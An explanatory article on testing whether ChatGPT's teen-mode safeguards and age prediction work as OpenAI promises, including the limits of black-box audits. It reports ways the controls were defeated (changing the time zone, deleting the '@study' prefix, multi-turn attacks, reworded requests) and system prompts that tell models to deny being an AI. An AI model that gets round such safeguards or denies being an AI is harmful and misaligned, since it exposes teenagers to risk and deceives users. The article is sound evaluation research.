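# Testing whether user-conditional safety policies behave as specified

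## Safety rules that depend on who the user is

Some AI products apply different safety rules to different users. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is open to anyone aged 13 or over, but it is meant to apply stricter rules to users under 18. A 13-year-old might say she is 19 when she signs up, ask about puberty, and a week later ask about a crash diet. If OpenAI's software has classified her account as a minor's by then, ChatGPT is supposed to withhold material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Otherwise, she gets the answer a 19-year-old would get.

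The chat is a poor guide to whether an account has been classified as a teen's. Testers from the advocacy group Common Sense Media posed as a 13-year-old on adult accounts, and ChatGPT replied to one of them, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." But the accounts stayed in the adult category, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). This can happen because the language model writes its reply from the conversation, which included the age, while separate software uses a wider set of evidence to assign the account to an age group. That assignment determines whether the teen safeguards apply.

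A *user-conditional policy* is a safety rule whose content depends on facts about the user, such as age, verified profession or location. A ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent applies to everyone, so an evaluator can check it from the transcript alone. The transcript is not enough for a user-conditional policy, because the same frank answer about fasting can be right for a 30-year-old woman and a violation for a 13-year-old girl. An ordinary rule defines the acceptable responses as a function of the request, A(x), while a user-conditional rule defines them as a function of the request and the user's category, A(x, c). To check a user-conditional rule, an evaluator has to know c and whether the product identified c correctly.

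Some safety rules depend on the user's age. Meta's teen accounts on Instagram are similar to ChatGPT's, with stricter content, chat and privacy settings than regular accounts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*). Rules based on verified profession or organisation tend to loosen limits. Anthropic lets security professionals who pass a check use its Claude models with fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted defenders. Location can determine whether a feature is available. ChatGPT users can connect their medical records only in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. Rules can also depend on past conduct. OpenAI deactivates accounts over violent threats, and it now also notifies parents when it closes a teenager's account for this reason.

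A user's access can also depend on several conditions at once, such as country, age and a family link. An American teenager may connect medical records where a provider supports it, but a parent who has linked accounts with the teenager can turn off the whole health feature.

### What ChatGPT for Teens is

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it is a mode, not a separate app, and that it starts automatically when ChatGPT has grounds to treat the user as a teenager. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, describes the mode more fully as a package of settings, prompts, interface changes and classifiers (programs that sort text or accounts into categories), which applies whenever OpenAI knows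 or suspects that a user is aged 13 to 17.

Part of this is a set of rules for the language model. In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives four commitments behind them:

- put teen safety first, even where that conflicts with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and real-world support;
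- treat teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults;
- set clear expectations.

The August launch introduced stricter rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model must keep romantic language out of chats with under-18s, must not foster emotional reliance on itself, and must not present itself as conscious or as having feelings.

A setting named "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default in teenagers' accounts, and the teenager cannot turn it off. OpenAI says it may reduce material including gore, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The accounts also have a study mode that offers hints and questions instead of answers, reminders to take breaks, and a caution before some image uploads. OpenAI shows no advertisements in these accounts. A parent can receive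 safety notifications only if both parent and teenager have agreed to link their accounts.

Any of these parts can fail while the others work. OpenAI also rolled the features out to teen accounts gradually, so in late August an account could be classified as a teen account without yet having all the announced features.

### From the person to the response

When a teenager sends a message, the system uses signals from the account to assign the user to a group, applies the rules for that group, and then responds.

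The chain starts with the user's age, which OpenAI estimates but does not routinely verify, as Ortutay reports. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published when the rollout began in January, lists the signals it uses as how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. At an April meeting with European online-safety organisations, the company mentioned language and device settings as well, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). None of these sources gives the weight of each signal, the point at which an account changes category, or the amount of use the model needs before it can make a sound prediction.

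These signals build up at very different speeds. The stated age is available from the first minute, and revealing topics can accumulate in an afternoon. A daily pattern, such as silence during lessons and activity from four o'clock, takes days or weeks to appear. Account age can't be sped up at all, so a test that relies on a three-month-old account takes three months to prepare from a new one.

The *sorting step* assigns each account to a category. It can use an age the user declares, an age the software predicts, or an age the user proves, often with a government document. According to a second help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, any of the three can put an account into teen mode. A user who declares an age of 15 is placed in teen mode at sign-up. If a user declares an age of 19, OpenAI may still update its prediction and move the account into teen mode later, in which case it sends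 the user an email and a prompt to verify their age.

Adults whom the software has misjudged as minors can correct the error by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or, as in Italy, both. OpenAI receives the date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID or selfie, and it stops running age prediction on the account once the user has verified.

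This repair only helps adults who are wrongly placed in teen mode, because the restrictions give them a reason to verify their age. A 13-year-old in the adult category gets no prompt and has no reason to complain, and ChatGPT does not show the "Verify age" option in the settings of accounts it already treats as 18 or older. User complaints are therefore likely to come from far more misplaced adults than misplaced children, whatever the true numbers are.

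OpenAI also defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It does not explain how this applies to a new account with an adult age on file and almost no other information. Read literally, the rule would put nearly every new adult into teen mode until they had used ChatGPT for a while. Presumably OpenAI relies heavily on the stated age at first, but that is a guess.

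ChatGPT users whose accounts are eligible for age prediction can see under Settings > Account whether they are treated as under 18 or as 18 and over. A tester can check the category there instead of inferring it from the tone of the replies. The setting doesn't show a score or a reason for the classification.

Part of the sorting step is missing for some users. On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out, since they provide little or no account information to sort by. Age prediction also reached countries at different times. In January OpenAI expected to bring it to the European Union within weeks, but in April Better Internet for Kids recorded that it was still not available there. During those months, age prediction might have moved an American teenager with a false birth date into the teen category, but it could not have done so for a French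 teenager with the same habits.

The next link is the *treatment step*, which applies a category's rules to an account once it is in that category. For a teenager on ChatGPT, this step applies the model rules, content limits and features described above. The last link is the response, which appears on the screen. It is limited evidence about the earlier links because the Model Spec's general principles cover both adults and teenagers. A careful, kind reply to a distressed 13-year-old could come from either the adult or the teen version of the product.

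The sorting step and the treatment step need separate tests. Suppose the sorting step catches 80 of every 100 teenagers who signed up as adults, and the treatment step then handles a risky request properly 90% of the time. Then 72 of the 100 teenagers get the treatment the policy promises. An evaluator who uses only accounts with a stated age of 13 will measure the 90% rate but learn nothing about the 20 teenagers the sorting step missed.

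*Conformance* is agreement between what a policy prescribes for a user and what happens to that user. It can fail in two ways. *Under-protection* means giving a covered user too few safeguards, as with the 13-year-old in the adult version. *Over-protection* means giving an uncovered user safeguards meant for someone else. Soon after the January rollout, TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* that adults were stuck in teen mode and had to hand over more personal details to get out. Professional access schemes can make the same two kinds of error, by turning away a real security researcher or letting in an impostor. How often a sorting step makes either mistake is a separate question from what happens to the account afterwards.

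### Why a test account is a poor stand-in

An *account history* is everything a system has accumulated about an account: its age, times of use, topics, past conversations and links to other accounts. A *test account* is one that an evaluator creates or runs to observe how the system treats that kind of user. A *fresh account* is a test account with little or no history. Fresh accounts make testing difficult because, judging by the published signals, much of what the sorting step uses is account history.

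The most obvious difference is that the test account is days old, while a real 13-year-old may have had an account for a year. Account age is one of the signals, but OpenAI does not say whether a new account counts as evidence of a young user, as no evidence either way, or as a reason for the model to wait.

Test accounts also differ from real teenagers' accounts in how they are used, because testers work in concentrated sessions. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for instance, describes three-hour sessions in which its testers ran close to 400 prompts. A teenager who asks for help with fractions on Tuesday evening and about a video game on Saturday sends fewer prompts, further apart. Testers could imitate a student's schedule, but the Institute's testers used their adult-registered accounts both during and after school hours, and for only seven days.

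The tester also chooses the topics, and someone checking whether age prediction will respond has good reason to fill the chats with school lockers, summer camps and puberty. An actual child might go a month without mentioning any of them. A test account may therefore look more like a teenager's than a real teenager's account does in its topics, but much less like one in its timing and account age. These distortions have opposite effects, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out which is larger without knowing how the system weights these signals. If a test account stays in the adult category, that shows how the system classified that account, but it does not by itself give the share of real 13-year-olds the system misses.

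Missing history can also affect the treatment step. OpenAI told the Institute that notifications can go out only after a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, so a tester who starts right after linking two accounts is testing a feature that is not yet running.

Evaluators often work with a *synthetic persona*, an invented user profile that a human tester or a language model acts out, such as a 14-year-old with a set family background and a list of things to disclose. A language model that writes the user's side of the conversation is a *simulated user*, which makes long exchanges easy to produce. A *paired test* compares two users or requests that differ only in the attribute under test, such as the same question from an account with a stated age of 15 and from another with a stated age of 30. *Audit access* is whatever a provider lets an evaluator see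 or do beyond what an ordinary user can, such as reading the age model's estimate for an account when the user sees only the category.

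## Turning a published policy into claims that can be tested

Before testing, an evaluator has to write down what the provider has promised, to which users and under what conditions. OpenAI's promises about teenagers are spread across a launch announcement, help pages, the Model Spec, system cards and legal terms, and the same failure can break one promise but not another.

The August announcement has a fixed date and the boldest wording. The help pages have the current terms and most of the qualifications, but OpenAI often revises these pages. For example, it added the waiting period for parental alerts to a help page after reviewing a draft of the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment. Evaluators therefore need to save a dated copy of every page they rely on, or they can't show what parents could have read at the time of the test.

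OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but a deployed model can fall short of it. When OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, it said that its current models did not yet fully meet the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, now include tests of how the models handle sensitive requests by teen-specific standards. OpenAI lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content among the areas covered. The results are evidence about how ChatGPT treats users once it identifies them as teenagers, but they can't show whether it identifies teenagers correctly.

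The legal documents are mostly useful for showing which commitments they omit. OpenAI states flatly on its help page about age prediction that it will not show ads in accounts it predicts belong to minors. Reviewers working with the Institute examined more than 31 OpenAI policies and found no such commitment in the privacy and legal documents.

### A decision table for ChatGPT

The table below sorts OpenAI's current wording by user. "Firm" marks a plain statement of what happens, "hedged" marks a statement of what may happen or may help, and "silent" means OpenAI promises that user nothing. Most entries come from the help pages on teen mode and age prediction and from three other OpenAI help pages: *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* and *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

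| User | Placement | Sensitive content | Ads | Alerts to a parent | Study Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared teen, linked to a parent | Firm: teen mode, if the account is "eligible" | Firm that the setting starts on; hedged on its effect | Firm: none | Hedged: "may", in "limited situations" | Firm that eligible new chats start in Study mode; silent on their staying there |
| Declared teen, not linked | Firm: teen mode, if "eligible" | Firm that the setting is on; hedged on its effect | Firm: none | Silent | The same, if the teen sets the hours |
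| Teen registered as an adult | Hedged: a new prediction "may" move the account | Silent until the account moves | Silent until the account moves | Silent | Silent |
| Adult mistaken for a teen | Firm: an adult whom a prediction moved can leave by verifying | As for an unlinked teen until then | Firm: none until then | Silent | As for an unlinked teen until then |
| Verified adult | Firm: no further age prediction | Firm: the setting goes off when teen mode ends | Silent | Firm: teen alerts stop | Firm: a parent's schedule stops applying |

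OpenAI's promises are weakest for the teenager who registered as an adult. Every promise in that row depends on a prediction that "may" move the account, and OpenAI adds that age prediction is not perfect. The Institute's testers acted like 13-year-olds on adult accounts for a week without being moved, but given this wording, their result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its help-page promise.

OpenAI's announcement looks stricter because it says that users are "automatically placed" in teen mode if its system estimates that they are under 18. But to show a breach, a tester would have to know the system's estimate for the account. If an account stays in adult mode, the system may never have estimated that the user was under 18, in which case OpenAI has done what it said.

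The word "eligible" also limits most of the firm promises about placement. On its page about teen mode, OpenAI says only that the mode is for eligible teen accounts on free and paid personal plans. A tester whose account never enters teen mode should ask OpenAI whether the account was eligible before reporting a failure.

### When a failure counts as a breach

One good counterexample is enough to show that a firm promise has been broken. OpenAI tells parents that Quiet Hours set times when their teenager "cannot use ChatGPT". The Institute found that a teenager could get back in by changing the device's time zone, which breaches that promise on any ordinary reading.

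Testers can't disprove a claim that something "may" happen, no matter how many cases they find where it doesn't. In nearly 2,000 prompts on teen accounts, the Institute's testers saw two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. This is a fair criticism of the product, but OpenAI promises only reminders that "may encourage breaks". The announcement makes a firmer promise of cues that "consistently identify ChatGPT as AI". But those cues could be labels on the screen, so a reply in which ChatGPT plays a boyfriend without mentioning that it is an AI wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

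"Help reduce" is easier to test than it looks, because it is a comparison. OpenAI says its sensitive-content setting lowers the chance of certain responses and "does not guarantee" that every response will be appropriate. One gory reply is therefore no breach. If the promise is true, though, the rate of such replies should be lower with the setting on than with it off:

P(sensitive reply | setting on) < P(sensitive reply | setting off)

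A parent with a linked account may be able to switch the setting off, which would let an evaluator run the same prompts on the same teen account with the setting on and off. If 200 prompts produce 30 graphic replies with the setting off, 12 graphic replies with it on would support the claim, but 29 would lend it almost no support. Each run should use new chats, because OpenAI warns that existing conversations may keep their old behaviour after a change. In December 2025, OpenAI promised "extra care" on topics such as disordered eating and dangerous substances, which evaluators can test in much the same way by comparing teen accounts with adult ones.

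Whether a response violates policy sometimes depends on which document the evaluator uses. A tester on a 17-year-old's account asked ChatGPT to act out a scene in which gunfire starts while a father and his daughter are at a carnival. ChatGPT said it would keep the violence non-graphic and then narrated the scene in the first person. OpenAI says on its help page that it may reduce violent roleplay, and one such scene is compatible with that. But the under-18 section of the Model Spec, as the Institute quotes it, rules out first-person violent roleplay "even if it is non-graphic", so the response violated that rule.

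OpenAI says parents get alerts in "limited high-risk situations", but outsiders can't tell exactly which situations qualify. The Institute got no alerts from new linked accounts after explicit talk of suicide, but OpenAI sends self-harm alerts only if trained reviewers identify a serious concern, and it warns that they may miss some. It is better to judge separately whether OpenAI kept its promise and whether the promise was good enough, since a product can do what was promised and still be unsafe.

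### The Study Hours case

Study Hours show how much those two verdicts can differ. In July 2026 OpenAI gave parents a control that made Study mode "on by default whenever a teen starts a new chat". The August launch added a schedule. Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reported that the feature "will automatically turn on Study Mode" at set times, and the online-safety organisation Internet Matters tells parents in its guide to choose when Study Mode "will be active". OpenAI also tells parents that teenagers can't change the settings their parents manage. A parent who reads all this and sets Study Hours from four to six o'clock could reasonably expect ChatGPT to coach their child through homework during that time rather than simply do it.

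OpenAI makes a narrower promise on its help pages, that eligible new chats start in Study mode during those hours. The schedule works by putting "@study" in front of each message. The Institute's testers had to delete the prefix only once per chat and saw no confirmation screen. ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. In *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users they can exit by putting the cursor next to the Study token and pressing Backspace or Delete.

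Besides deleting the prefix, a student can leave Study mode by choosing "Show me the answer" in a pop-up. The Institute ran 40 homework assignments on each of two accounts, one for a 13-year-old and one for a 17-year-old, using a Pythagorean theorem problem set and a history writing prompt. The pop-up appeared in 43% of responses on the younger account, which had Study Hours on, and in 90% on the older one, where the tester had typed "@study". With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of the 80 runs and did the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had done the assignment in about 80% of runs.

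The Institute called Study Hours "a default, not a lock", but acknowledged that OpenAI's help centre describes them accurately, so the lack of a lock is not a breach. A breach would be a new, ordinary chat that starts outside Study mode during the scheduled hours. OpenAI excludes chats already under way, so a chat opened at 3:55 that stays outside Study mode after a 4:00 start would not count. It also excludes chats inside GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) and Projects (workspaces that group related chats).

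OpenAI offers a stricter setting in some ChatGPT Edu workspaces, which schools and universities manage. An administrator can require Study mode, and the control for choosing it then disappears. Parents don't have this setting, and a conformance test can't determine whether they should, because that is a question about what the policy ought to be.

### Where the promise and the product part

When a result doesn't match the table, the mismatch may come from the documents. In its guide to parental controls, OpenAI writes that linking a teenager's account "adds safeguards" against graphic content and several kinds of roleplay. On the page about the sensitive-content setting, OpenAI writes that the safeguard is on by default for teen accounts generally. A paired test of a linked and an unlinked account should find a difference if linking adds protection, but none if every teen account already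 has it. The evaluator has to decide which claim to test before collecting data. A smaller conflict concerns Study mode. OpenAI writes on one page that Study Hours have replaced an older parental setting, but still lists both on another.

ChatGPT can also misclassify a teenager who gave her real age. It moves accounts out of teen mode when it identifies the holder as 18 or older. According to OpenAI, the user and any linked parent get about a week's notice before the protections and the parental link end. If the user is actually 16, her parent can't correct the mistake, because only she can verify her age. Even after she does, they may have to link their accounts again.

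If the account is in the right category and the reply is still wrong, as with the carnival scene, the treatment step has failed. Before concluding this, a tester should check the age category in the account settings. But the settings screen can be misleading. OpenAI reports a bug in its mobile apps that shows a "Verify age" option to people who can't use it.

Some changes take effect late, as parental alerts do on newly linked accounts. After an adult passes verification, the account may take up to an hour to update. OpenAI is also still rolling out alerts for conversations that ChatGPT ends over threats of violence, so two linked accounts tested on the same afternoon can differ because of the rollout rather than their users.

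The policy or the product can also change during or after the test. OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, a month after the Institute finished testing. Anyone who scores the September transcripts should use the version that was in force during the tests. The Institute also ran the two rounds of its before-and-after comparison one after the other, so it could not separate the effect of teen mode from any change OpenAI made to the underlying model in between.

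### Specifications from other sources

*SpecEval* (2025) tests models against the specifications their developers publish. Other researchers have written their own policies to test against, or found the rules by reading the instructions developers give to models or by asking the models what rules they follow.

Writing the policy removes any doubt about what it requires. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to generate 300 policies for businesses in 30 industries and put each one in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. It then tested six models on 1,100 prohibitions from these policies. When the user made a single forbidden request, the models broke the rule less than 4% of the time. When another model planned a conversation to gradually get the tested model to break the rule, the failure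 rate ranged from 25% for GPT-4o to 84% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The two figures are not quite comparable, since the higher one counts a rule as broken if any of up to five attempts succeeded. The model that judged the replies also agreed only moderately with human annotators. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain it, because friendly conversations that ended in one forbidden request produced failures in at most 8% of cases. An evaluator who asks each question only once may therefore miss failures that a persistent teenager would produce within five attempts.

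Varshney and colleagues left out every rule that depends on something the conversation can't show. Their example is an assistant that may give medical advice if a physician has authorised it. The study therefore excludes user-conditional rules. It tests how well a model follows instructions it has received, which corresponds to part of the treatment step, and it has no sorting step.

System prompts bring the evaluator closer to what a company has deployed. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and marked each as protecting users or working against them. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only about 24% had them in all eight areas the researchers examined, including privacy, honesty about being an AI, and harm prevention. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction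 that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI language model.

An audit like this can catch a missing rule that no sample of chats would reveal with certainty. But a model may not follow its instructions, as the failure rates above show. The prompt would be only part of the specification for ChatGPT for Teens, which also relies on classifiers and account settings.

The cheapest approach is to ask the model. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their safety rules in 45 categories of harm, and then tested them in fresh conversations on requests from existing benchmarks. The study has 47,496 observations. Its consistency score is the share of scoreable requests on which a model did what its stated rule predicted:

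| Model | Consistency score | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 0 |

Most of the mismatches came from models that claimed to refuse a whole category of requests but complied with some. The exact scores deserve some caution for three reasons. First, many of the harmful requests were reworded versions of a smaller set, and rewording cut GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 67% to 23%, so the score partly measures how easily rewording gets past a model's refusals. Second, a substantive reply counted as compliance if it contained none of 48 stock refusal phrases, and this rule could misclassify a tactful redirection. Third, Mittal describes the judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models tested, but it is one of them.

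Even with better scoring, these self-descriptions would not be good evidence of a deployed policy. Mittal claims to have found only the rules the models state when asked, not their underlying rules. Much of a user-conditional policy also operates outside the model. Separate software assigns the age category, and a parent alert goes through OpenAI's reviewers. In one of the Institute's tests, on a 16-year-old's account linked to a parent with notifications on, ChatGPT told the user that it wouldn't contact parents, but OpenAI might still have done so.

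OpenAI invites teenagers to ask ChatGPT which parental controls apply to their accounts, so some answers may reflect the actual settings. A tester can treat such an answer as a lead and check it against the settings page.

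## What tests from outside can and cannot establish

Most people who test consumer chatbots have only *black-box access*, which means they can create accounts, send messages and read the responses, but can't inspect the software. They can measure very precisely how well providers keep some promises, but simple algebra shows why they can't test others, however many prompts they send.

### The protection that covered users receive

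Take everyone a policy covers, such as all the 13- to 17-year-olds on ChatGPT. Let s be the chance that the system sorts one of them into the right category. Let r1 be the rate of protected responses inside that category and r0 the rate outside it. Covered users then receive protection at this rate:

protection = s × r1 + (1 − s) × r0

Suppose r1 is 0.95 and r0 is 0.60. r0 is well above zero because ChatGPT's general safety rules also apply to adults. If the system sorts 80% of teenagers correctly, protection is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If it sorts none of them correctly, protection is 0.60. Tests on accounts that declare a teenage age would give 0.95 in both cases.

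The average can hide a large difference between groups of teenagers. Suppose 70% give their real age and age prediction catches a third of the rest, so s is again 0.8. Teenagers who gave their real age are protected at a rate of 0.95, while those who signed up as adults are protected at a rate of 0.72.

Both response rates have to describe covered users. Testers should therefore measure r0 with teenage personas on adult accounts, not adult personas, because a 13-year-old in the adult category may mention her age, and the model may then answer more carefully. Measuring r1 on declared accounts assumes that ChatGPT treats a teenager the same way whether she declared her age or the system predicted it and moved her account. OpenAI says that teen protections apply in both cases, but a tester can't check this until the system has moved at least one account.

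There may also be a state between the two categories. According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI says age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get added content protections that are weaker than those in teen mode. If a share w of covered users is in this interim state, and the protection rate there is rw, the formula needs another term:

protection = s × r1 + w × rw + (1 − s − w) × r0

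### Why more fresh accounts don't help

Two hypothetical versions of ChatGPT both give interim protections for 14 days to a teenager who registers as a 19-year-old. The protection rate during those days is 0.75. Version A then moves her account into teen mode, where the rate is 0.95. Version B drops the interim protections and leaves her in adult mode, where the rate is 0.60. Over her first 90 days, her average protection rate is 0.92 with version A and 0.62 with version B.

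A tester who runs accounts for seven days will measure 0.75 on both versions. Running 1,000 accounts instead of ten makes that estimate much more precise but doesn't show what happens on day 15. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test of adult-registered accounts has the same problem, because it lasted seven days and so ended within the two-week period that OpenAI described to Axios.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of this example. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) models a personalised platform as an unknown function. Its inputs are an account's visible signals, such as a stated age, and the account's history of interactions. Its output is a probability distribution over what the user sees next. Two such functions can give the same output for every history of up to seven days and different outputs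 for every longer one, so an auditor cannot distinguish them using week-old accounts, however many there are.

An outside auditor also can't query the function again with a different history, as Morosini and colleagues point out, so the auditor has to build up each history in real time. Someone with direct access to the age model could, in principle, run it on a stored or edited history.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies a standard statistical argument to the choice between deploying an AI system and holding it back after an audit. Suppose each possible audit record has the same probability in a safe world as in a harmful one. Any rule based on the record must then deploy with the same probability, p, in both worlds, and hold back with the same probability, q. The rule's error rate is therefore p in the harmful world, where deploying is wrong, and q in the safe world,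 where holding back is wrong. If the rule declines to decide with probability r, then p + q = 1 − r, so the larger error rate is at least (1 − r)/2.

If versions A and B would produce the same test record, an evaluator who declines to decide 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time for one of the versions. The evaluator can lower this minimum only by declining more often or by getting a record that differs between the versions. Someone who has only week-old accounts should decline to say whether ChatGPT is version A or version B.

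Behera and Payal also tested a remedy on 272 simulated pairs of safe and harmful systems. The remedy was a monitor that collected new outcomes after deployment, each labeled with the group of users it affected. After 20,000 attempted observations, the monitor met their standard for correct decisions on every pair. But in a separate experiment, it reached the required reliability within 20,000 attempts under only four of 18 combinations of conditions. It took longer when the affected group was rare, the harm rate was close to the safety threshold, or some outcomes were missing.

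This remedy assumes that outcomes are independent, harm rates are stable, and missing data is unrelated to harm. It also requires each user's group label, which is the hardest requirement to meet for teen safety. The teenagers who matter most here registered as adults, so the provider's records may put them in the wrong group.

A tester could tell versions A and B apart without new access by assuming that OpenAI reaches a final decision on every account within two weeks. The tester could then run accounts for 15 days and look at the result. But OpenAI says that age predictions can change over time, so an account's category on day 15 may differ from its category on day 200.

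If more teenage behaviour can only make the system more likely to place an account in teen mode, the rate for fresh accounts is a minimum for older accounts with the same kind of use. This assumption is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't promise it. The system also moves accounts out of teen mode. And because OpenAI said in January that it would continuously refine the model, an account's category could change when the model does.

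Without such an assumption, the evaluator needs evidence from accounts with long histories. These could be test accounts used for months or the accounts of real teenagers whose ages are known. OpenAI could also run its age model on such histories and share the results.

### Whether better-chosen prompts help

Testers might hope to make up for missing history by choosing their prompts well. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives limits on this for systems that behave differently when a hidden condition, or trigger, is present. The trigger has probability ε in tests and at least δ in real use. L is the difference in average harm with and without it. After m independent tests, any estimate of the risk in real use has an expected error, in the worst case, of at least:

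(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

For age prediction, the trigger could be a long account history. If every test uses a fresh account, ε is zero and the last factor stays at 1, however large m becomes. Suppose 90% of the teenagers have long histories, and correct sorting would raise their protection from 0.60 to 0.95. The formula gives a minimum error of 0.9 × 0.35 / 4, or about 0.08. The actual minimum is higher, because the two possible answers are 0.315 apart and any single estimate must miss one of them by about 0.16 or more.

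In Srivastava's analysis, testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers still face the limit if a random function scatters the triggers so that every possible prompt has the same small chance of hitting one. ChatGPT's age prediction is much less hidden because OpenAI publishes several of the signals it uses. Testers can try to produce those signals, although some take weeks. Srivastava's results concern worst-case systems and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like them.

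In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) reach a related result for audits of yes-or-no classifiers that measure a gap between groups, such as a difference in how often each gets a favourable decision. If the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling, because the model's answer to one query doesn't constrain its answers to others.

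Their proof assumes that the auditor knows which family of models the platform uses and which group each possible input belongs to. It also assumes that the platform can change its model after the audit, as long as it keeps the same answers to the audited queries. A random sample of teenagers' accounts with known ages would still be an excellent way to estimate s, but an outside tester can't draw that sample, and a batch of new accounts is not a substitute.

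For some other questions, more queries can make up for limited access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. In one task, the auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions using between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Across 1,650 small classifiers, the number of queries and the size of the auditor mattered more than access to the classifier's internal workings. Access to the internals was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

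The result on group gaps is encouraging for tests of the treatment step, where an evaluator can write as many relevant prompts as the budget allows. It applies much less to the sorting step, because Goyal and colleagues varied access to the model's internals while letting the auditor query the inputs that mattered. For age prediction, an important input is months of account history, which a new account can't supply.

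### What the Age setting adds

A risky reply could come from a failure in either the sorting step or the treatment step. Testers can tell which step failed by checking the Age entry in ChatGPT's account settings, which shows the account's category.

An evaluator could register 40 accounts with an adult age, use them as teenagers would for a month, and then read the entry on each. If the entry is "under 18" for ten of them, the estimate of s is 0.25 for accounts with that kind of history. The evaluator can then estimate r1 from the replies to those ten accounts and r0 from the replies to the other 30. Accounts registered with a teenage age can provide more evidence about r1.

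Without the entry, the evaluator would have to infer s from the replies. Rearranging the protection formula gives:

s = (protection − r0) / (r1 − r0)

With the earlier figures, this is (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.8. The calculation works only if the evaluator already knows r1 and r0 for this kind of user, and it magnifies errors. If measured protection is off by 0.03, the estimate of s will be off by almost 0.09. With one reply per account, the evaluator would need more than five times as many accounts to estimate s as precisely as by reading the category directly. If ChatGPT replied equally safely in both categories, s could not be estimated from the replies.

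OpenAI says that reviewing an account's age category does not change it, so a tester should be able to check every day and record when the account moves to another category without disturbing the experiment. The Age setting doesn't let users edit their date of birth, so a tester can't use it to switch one account between categories and needs separate accounts to compare the replies.

Because the entry gives no score or threshold, two accounts may both be labelled "18 or older" even though one scored far above the threshold and the other barely passed it. A small change in the threshold could reclassify the second account as under 18, and outside testers could not have predicted this.

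The timing is also unclear, because on day seven "18 or older" could mean that the system has judged the user to be an adult or that it has not made a prediction yet. An account with the interim protections that Fried reports would presumably also show "18 or older", since OpenAI describes only two categories. A tester who checks the entry daily can see when it changed, but if it hasn't changed, the tester can't tell from it how much longer to wait.

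The Age entry is also only OpenAI's account of what its system is doing. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) argues that explanations from an untrusted remote service can't reliably show that its decisions aren't discriminatory, because the service can mislead users. There is no evidence that the Age entry is misleading in this way. Still, an evaluator should check whether accounts in the two categories differ as promised, for example in whether the user can turn off the sensitive-content setting.

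### What follows when nothing happens

Many tests of age prediction and parental alerts end without the event the tester was waiting for. Suppose each of n independent accounts has the same chance, p, of producing the event. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest event rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

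This value of p is the 95% upper limit on the event rate, because if the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one event.

| Independent accounts with no event | 95% upper limit on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples, 3 divided by n is a good approximation. Srivastava uses the same reasoning to calculate that 2,996 independent queries give a 95% chance of finding a trigger that appears once in every thousand.

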